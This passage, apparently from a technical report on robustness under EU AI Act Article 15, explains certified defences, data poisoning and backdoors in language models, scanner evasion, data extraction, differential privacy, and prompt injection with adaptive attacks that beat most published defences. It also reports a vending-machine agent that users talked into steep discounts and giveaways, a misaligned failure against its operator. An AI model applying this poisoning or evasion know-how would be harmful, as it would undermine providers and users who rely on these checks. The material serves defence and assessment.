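A score of 0.3 and a constant of 1 give a radius of 0.3. With more classes, the program compares the chosen class with each rival and takes the smallest radius. No search is necessary, so computing a certificate takes only one run of the network (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

Keeping K small is hard because the upper bound for the whole network is the product of the constants of all its layers. Thirty layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of 237, which would shrink the radius in the example from 0.3 to about 0.001. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this growth by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate data without stretching it, so that no layer has a constant above 1. Its networks have up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

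### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over noisy copies of it. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

The guaranteed radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the majority's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 9,930 of 10,000 copies get the same answer. Because the count would vary with another 10,000 copies, the program calculates a lower bound on the true share with 99.9% confidence, which here is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

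The formula comes from the worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, the majority's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the share stays at 91% or more after a move of 0.5. At 1.16 it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of about 0.76 grey levels per value. The guarantee also covers changing one value from 0 to 255, but not turning a single black pixel white, which changes three values and has a Euclidean norm of 1.73.

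Extra copies don't help much. If all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is still only about 1.6, and 100,000 unanimous copies would raise it to 1.9. A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on ImageNet with a system that first cleans each copy using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise:

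| Noise σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 37.4% | 24.0% |

Their own method chooses the noise level separately for each image. It reached 74.0% at radius 0 and still certified 17.0% of images at radius 2.0.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

The next table lists some of the strongest published results. The limits are measured in different norms, so only rows with the same limit are directly comparable.

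| Images and limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost of one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 2/255 | Verification | 83.5% | 66.0% | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | One run |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 10,000 runs |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | One run |
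| ImageNet, Euclidean 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | One run |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 runs |

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved on the best smoothing results for CIFAR-10 at larger radii, by 2.7 points at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at a radius of 1.0.

Smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at radius 1.0, but it is far slower. Even for tiny CIFAR-10 images, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per certificate on one graphics card. A provider could certify a set of test images in the laboratory and, in operation, classify only about 100 noisy copies of each image, which is enough for a vote. It would have to sell the voting version, because the certificate doesn't apply to the classifier alone.

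The computation needed for certification is falling. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than smoothing with diffusion models, though less accurate on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

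Accuracy measured under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained model gets 75.3% of images right under AutoAttack, compared with the 35.5% certified by verification. That 35.5% isn't the record, since networks with a limited Lipschitz constant certify more at this size of change, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). On ImageNet, AdvXL keeps 70.4% accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean norm of up to 2, while the highest certified accuracy in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 25.2%.

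Part of this gap is due to unfinished proofs. For a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of images at 2/255 and timed out on another 14.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The rest of the gap arises because networks that are easy to certify tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. A provider can separate the two effects by reporting certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same network, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does.

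The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is also a legal problem. The network certified at 8/255 misclassifies 43% of them, and it would be hard to call that an "appropriate level" of accuracy under Article 15, even with a strong robustness guarantee.

### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may trust "guaranteed" robustness more than they should, which is a security risk. They also find that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

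A certificate covers only the input changes specified in its definition, and stickers, rotations and new lighting usually exceed a small norm bound. Researchers can define other kinds of change, but the proofs tend to cover only very small ones. One set of 100 cases in the verification competition involves a camera moving indoors. The leading programs decided 99 of them, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

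A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a scan classifier misses a tumour, a program may well prove that the classifier would also miss it in every slightly different scan. Similarly, an attacker who changes an image by more than the certified radius may get a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

A certificate for one image also doesn't apply to the next. A certified accuracy of 52.4% describes a test set, and it predicts performance in use only if the images there are similar. A proof can cover much more when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have only five, so programs can check entire regions of possible flight situations. The same approach might work for a small credit-scoring network. Its provider could try to prove that declaring an additional loan never improves any applicant's score. This type of property is called monotonicity,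 and the competition already includes it. Such a proof would be more informative about the product than one covering only forms altered within a norm limit, although it wouldn't expose an applicant who hides a loan.

The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the system. A certificate for an image classifier doesn't cover the camera, the software that crops the image or the person who acts on the result. It doesn't rule out a backdoor with a large trigger either. The running network's arithmetic can also differ from the proof's, because verification programs often assume exact numbers while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that results in borderline cases can change with the software that runs the network.

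### Attempts to certify language models

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel brightness can, so certificates for language models have to be based on either the number of changed characters or words, or numerical representations of sentences. The competition includes a set of 1,080 cases that use numerical representations. The designers of this set took sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variations with the same meaning, and converted them into lists of 30 numbers. The programs then had to prove or refute that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box around each group. The two best programs decided every case, proving 418 and refuting 662. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the model that converts the sentences. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the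 box, where the proof doesn't apply.

SmoothLLM applies the idea of smoothing to jailbreaks. It randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, runs them all through the language model and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If each altered copy has a probability α of not producing a jailbreak, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

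Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the guarantee is 99.4%. However, the calculation of α assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. If a quarter of attacks with at least k changed characters still worked, α would fall to 0.6 and the guarantee to 83%. The paper proposes a weaker, more realistic assumption based on such measurements, but this ties the guarantee to attacks that someone has already tested.

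*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids assumptions about how attacks behave. Its method judges whether a prompt is harmful by classifying many copies of it, each keeping only a random selection of the words that carry meaning. If an attacker changes only a few words, many copies will contain none of them. Suppose a prompt has 50 such words, each copy keeps ten, and the classifier is right on 95% of copies before the attack. If the attacker changes two words, about 64% of copies contain neither, so the classifier is still right on at least 59% of copies even if it fails on all the others. With three changed words, a correct majority is no longer certain. Keeping fewer words per copy would extend the guarantee to more changed words but make the prompt harder to understand. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

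Smoothing also takes a lot of computation on large models. It requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies how to reduce that number. If a chatbot takes five seconds per answer, generating 10,000 answers one after another takes about 14 hours.

### The chance that a random change causes an error

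Certificates and attacks both concern the worst change to an input within a limit, whereas probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model's answer stays correct after a random change. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models.

Their results for one CIFAR-10 network show how much robustness to random changes can differ from robustness to attack. With ordinary training, the network's correct classifications stayed correct 97.6% of the time when every pixel value changed randomly by up to 0.03, or about eight grey levels. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 0%, because an attacker can find harmful changes even though they are rare.

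Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Their main measure leaves out images that the model gets wrong before any change. A provider needs to count those errors too. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives approximate figures for all images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.1 | AutoAttack |
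|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 58.5% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 46.3% |

The adversarially trained network does worst of the three when random noise is weak, because it makes more mistakes even without noise. It does best only when the noise is strong.

Probabilistic robustness suits paragraph 4 of Article 15, which covers errors and faults, because faults in a scanner's sensor, for example, aren't chosen to fool the model. It also gives a failure rate that the provider can compare with the residual risk it considers acceptable under Article 9. Since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, a provider would need a good reason not to train with random noise. In these experiments, training with noise took no longer than ordinary training and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point.

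The result depends on which type of random noise the tester chooses. At a noise level of 0.1, the ordinary network scored 61.7% with one type and 43.2% with another. Many faults, such as a dirty lens or a gradual change in a hospital's patients, don't resemble noise. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore lists other checks under Article 15, including stress tests and monitoring for data shifts.

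The measure is poor evidence of compliance with paragraph 5, which covers attacks, even if the attacker knows nothing about the model. Suppose a random change fools a classifier 1% of the time on a particular image. A single accidental change will probably do no harm, but someone who can submit 100 different random changes has a 63% chance that at least one works. Unlike Nolte and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the robustness requirement in Article 15 as also including resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass a system's safeguards. On their reading, a provider that tested only random changes would not have shown that its system is robust either.

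## Can poisoning and data extraction be prevented?

Adversarial training and certificates deal with altered inputs to a finished model. Article 15 also calls for measures against attackers who corrupt a model's training data or extract secrets from the model. A company that retrains its hiring software on recruiters' past choices, for example, has to consider who could plant false choices and what the model could reveal about past applicants.

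### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need to control 260 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a training set of 260 billion, or roughly 2,000 novels' worth of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text,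 then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, but it failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The result is limited to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. This is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

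The team's experiment with fine-tuning is more relevant to most providers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. A recruitment firm therefore doesn't become safer from poisoning just by collecting more data.

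Later studies have had different results on whether further training removes a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in the first training stage of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents. The backdoor survived and was strongest in the largest model. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training a model on clean examples of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The two studies planted different behaviour at different stages, so a provider can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

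The work on agents also suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. When Hu and colleagues used the weaker of their two triggers and reduced the number of poisoned documents to about 2,500, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it.

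Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

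According to the researchers, the model learns to associate the German with the number task because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name to account for it. Consistent with this explanation, the effect vanished when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions unrelated to numbers.

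The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised the share to 60.5%.

The researchers used small models and poisoned datasets they had built themselves, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice. But the finding means a company might buy a dataset, train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a working backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own clean records. To catch this, the company would have to test a model trained on the final mixture.

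### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and when. A lender that logs every edit to its loan records can trace a suspicious group of records to one employee's account.

A provider can check downloaded data against the publisher's cryptographic fingerprint, but a match doesn't show that the original data was clean. Even a reputable source may contain text from an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens that a training set takes from Wikipedia. Provenance is therefore most useful to a provider that collects its own data and knows everyone who can edit it.

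Filters are meant to remove poisoned examples before training. Because the number of surviving examples matters more than their share, a filter for web text has to be extremely thorough. Suppose 250 documents are enough for an attack and 100 are too few. If the attacker publishes 1,000 documents, the filter has to catch at least 90% of them to leave no more than 100. If the attacker publishes 10,000, it has to catch at least 99%. A stricter filter also discards more good data. A filter with a false alarm rate of 1% would remove a million harmless documents from a collection of 100 million.

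Poisoned training data may not look suspicious. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screening system similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small model misbehave.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a provider can still look for its effects in the trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models.

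These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

Attackers can adapt to a scanner as they do to other defences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a trigger in a model's parameters without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger phrase from all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested. It recovered nothing from 16 models in which an attacker who knew the method had kept traces of the trigger out of the layers it scans, and those backdoors were no less effective.

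Some methods look for the general subject of a trigger instead of its exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose safety rules stop working when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character but didn't find the lines themselves. An auditor would know where to look, although none of the prompts the method suggested set off the backdoor.

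### Certificates against poisoning

A provider can prove that a limited amount of poison has no effect on a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding an example can't move any of the others. The models then vote on each input.

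A poisoned example that the attacker adds ends up in one part and can change only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. The number of added or removed examples that the answer is certain to withstand is therefore

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for its closest rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

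Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 100. If 25 votes switch, the result is a tie at 125. The answer therefore withstands 25 poisoned examples if the original winner also wins ties, and 24 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example removes one version and adds another, which may affect two parts of the training data, so the same vote withstands only 12 altered examples.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

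| Images | Models | Clean accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With 250 models, each one is trained on only about 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and is right just 35% of the time on its own. Using more models can therefore weaken the guarantee as well as make the answers less accurate.

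Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 250 models, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and the predictions for half of the images withstood 124 changed labels. A dishonest recruiter who can record false decisions but can't edit CVs is an attacker of this kind, unlike applicants who submit fake CVs.

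*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the attack wouldn't work without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

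This approach is impractical for large language models. An answer needs a lead of 500 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents, which requires at least 500 separately trained models. The approach could be affordable for a credit-scoring model. A lender with a million loan records could train 500 small models on 2,000 records each, although it would have to check how much accuracy is lost.

### What can a provider check in someone else's model?

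Most companies that build on a language model never see its training data. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but a summary won't reveal 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

The checks a company can still make depend on how it gets the model. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can compare the file's fingerprint with the publisher's, run a backdoor scanner and keep a record of the version it tested. If it uses the model through another company's servers, it can't scan the parameters or be sure that the model stays the same from one day to the next, so it has to rely on its contract and on tests of the model's behaviour.

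Ordinary performance tests don't help find backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tasks. Even tests aimed at backdoors can miss them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that secretly sends data to an attacker when the system date is in 2026, while giving the user the same answer as before. A tester would miss this by using a 2025 date, or by using a 2026 date but checking only the agent's answers and not its actions.

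The company has much more control over its own fine-tuning data, and it can test the system after every retraining. It can also limit what the system is able to do, so that a backdoor causes less damage. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee that training data is clean.

### How attackers extract information

Confidentiality attacks exploit what a model has already learned. In membership inference, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data because the model's loss on it is unusually low.

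Average accuracy is a misleading measure of this risk. Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of the patients whose records trained a model and wrongly flags 0.1% of other patients. If the two groups are the same size, the attack is right only about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but 98% of the patients it flags were in the training data. A provider should therefore measure how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

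An attacker can also try to recover training text by giving a model the beginning of a document and letting it continue. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google tested its Gemma language models this way. The testers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. Every Gemma model trained in the usual way reproduced some text exactly or almost exactly, though newer versions did so less often. The testers had the training data, so they knew what to look for. An outsider would have to guess how a document begins, but could try many more beginnings.

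In model copying, the attacker sends many inputs to a model and trains an imitation on the answers. Simple models can be copied with very few inputs. If a credit model's score is a weighted sum of 20 facts about an applicant plus a constant, an attacker who sees exact scores can usually calculate the 20 weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen applications. The attacker can then use the copy to look for adversarial examples.

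Providers can make copying a model harder by rounding scores, returning only a decision or limiting the number of queries. But a bank may legitimately send thousands of applications a day, and a query limit high enough to allow this could also let an attacker inside the bank copy the model gradually. Preventing theft of the model file itself requires ordinary security, which the Code of Practice covers for the most capable models.

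### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. A randomised training method M meets the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Training must be almost as likely to produce a given kind of model without a person's record as with it. ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding this limit.

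If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the training data by at most e^ε. The last column of the table shows the effect for an attacker who initially puts the probability at 1%.

| ε | Maximum factor for the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | About 2,980 | 96.8% |

The attacker learns very little when ε = 1, but when ε = 8 the proof allows the attacker to become nearly certain, although real attacks may achieve far less. Two products that advertise differential privacy can therefore offer very different guarantees.

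The same factor limits the attack on patient records described above. With ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of the people in the data, not 5%. With ε = 8, the limit is too loose to rule out the attack.

To achieve this guarantee, the training program calculates separately how each example would change the model's parameters. It scales down any change above a set limit, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. No example can contribute more than the limit, so the noise hides whether any one example was in the training data. The program also has to track the privacy loss, which accumulates over the training steps.

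The noise reduces accuracy less when each training step averages over more examples. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, on about 518,000 text sequences per step, using 2,048 specialised chips. A hospital with 5,000 patient records can't average over that many examples, so it would have to accept a less accurate model or a larger ε.

### What the privacy costs

At its release in 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 10 billion. Google's extraction test found no memorised text in the model.

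The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

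*VaultGemma* concludes that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe.

VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, 39.5% of the statements in VaultGemma's texts on science topics were factually correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

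Developers can also apply differential privacy to the search for documents that a chatbot consults. In one experiment in *ScoreShield* (2026), a Gemma model answered 55.5% of questions correctly with an ordinary search. With ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39.4%, below the baseline of 46.4%. It recovered to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100. The privacy guarantee is then meaningless in practice, because it allows the odds to change by a factor with 44 digits.

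Such losses make it harder to reach the "appropriate level" of accuracy that Article 15 also requires. A less demanding option is to start with an ordinary language model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remains unprotected. But if a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its own patient letters, those letters may be the data that most needs protection. The hospital would have to state clearly that the privacy guarantee covers only those letters.

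### What the guarantee covers

Of the attacks listed in Article 15, providers can get the strongest formal guarantee against extraction of training data. Differential privacy provides a guarantee that covers every record in the training set at once, whereas a certificate against adversarial examples covers one input and one kind of change, and a certificate against poisoning covers one answer. The guarantee holds against any present or future attack method, even if the attacker has the model's parameters and knows every record except the one being targeted. Later fine-tuning on different data can't weaken it.

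The guarantee applies only to the unit the developer chose, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a sequence with seven copies, the guaranteed ε could rise to 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages gets no useful protection. A hospital could avoid this problem by treating all letters about one patient as a single unit, but that requires more noise.

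Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from copying a model, because the copy reproduces general patterns that the model is supposed to learn. It also doesn't hide general conclusions that affect individuals. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain job causes a lung disease, an insurer can apply this to a worker whose record was never in the data. Differential privacy also doesn't protect secrets in the developer's instructions or in documents the system reads while running.

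Differential privacy offers only slight protection against poisoning. With the privacy parameter ε set to 2, one poisoned sequence can make a given outcome of training at most about 7.4 times as likely. For 250 poisoned sequences, the bound rises to a factor of e^500, which is too large to be useful.

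## Can language models resist hostile instructions?

Data poisoning requires access to a model's training data, whereas prompt injection and jailbreaks only require the attacker to get text into a trained model's input. A job applicant can do this with a hiring tool by submitting a CV.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

When a recruitment firm uses a language model to score a CV, the firm's instruction and the CV become one sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. If the applicant has added white text instructing the model to approve the CV, the model receives that text in the same form as the firm's instruction.

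Developers can mark where each part of a prompt comes from, but the model receives these markers as tokens, like the rest of the prompt. The markers make the model more likely to treat the CV as something to assess, but do not guarantee that it will.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls that comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer with this surname", and supplies the surname separately. The database can then only treat what someone typed into the form as a surname. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

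To score the CV, a language model has to interpret it, and it does so with the same parameters that interpret the firm's instruction. It has no stage at which the command is fixed and only data can follow. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks there is a good chance that the problem will never be completely fixed in language models.

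### Is a hostile sentence an adversarial example?

It is hard to say whether the line of white text in the CV counts as a "small perturbation" under CEN-CENELEC's definition of an adversarial example. It might add 15 words to a 600-word CV, or 2.5%. A recruiter sees no change, but the model's answer may go from rejection to interview. If the applicant wrote the whole CV with the model in mind, there is no original to compare it with.

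Limiting the size of changes to an image is useful because it keeps the correct label the same. A stop sign is still a stop sign when every pixel value has moved by four grey levels. In text, the size of a change doesn't determine whether the meaning stays the same. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can preserve its meaning.

Article 15 is broader than the draft's definition. It describes adversarial examples and model evasion as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and sets no limit on their size. "Mistake" is an awkward word here, since a model that follows a clearly worded instruction from the wrong person is still doing what its developer trained it to do.

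Some manipulation doesn't look like an attack. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and robustness are all poor measures of an agent's performance, though robustness comes closest.

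A provider should therefore list prompt injection as a separate threat and test its hiring tool against hidden instructions as well as misspelt words.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a test of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose defences of four kinds:

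- Three change the prompt, for example by marking which text is trusted or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks.
- Two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test task that the model will fail if an injection has diverted it.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They trained an attacking model by trial and error, had another model repeatedly revise its most promising attempts, and in one case used gradients. They also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

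The table shows how seven of the defences performed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages and files that may contain injections. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The adaptive attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Kind | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
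|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON appear perfect against the fixed attack but fail against the adaptive one in most scenarios. The successful adaptive attacks also took few queries, with a median of 14 to 46 before the first success, depending on the defence.

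The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases against four of them, including Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The fifth, Data Sentinel, is designed to detect when an input has diverted a model from its task. The attackers evaded it every time and made the model perform their task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

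Using a more robust model helped more than most of the defences. With no defence added, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered this to 47%, the best result for any combination of model and defence. Nasr and colleagues think a larger attack budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

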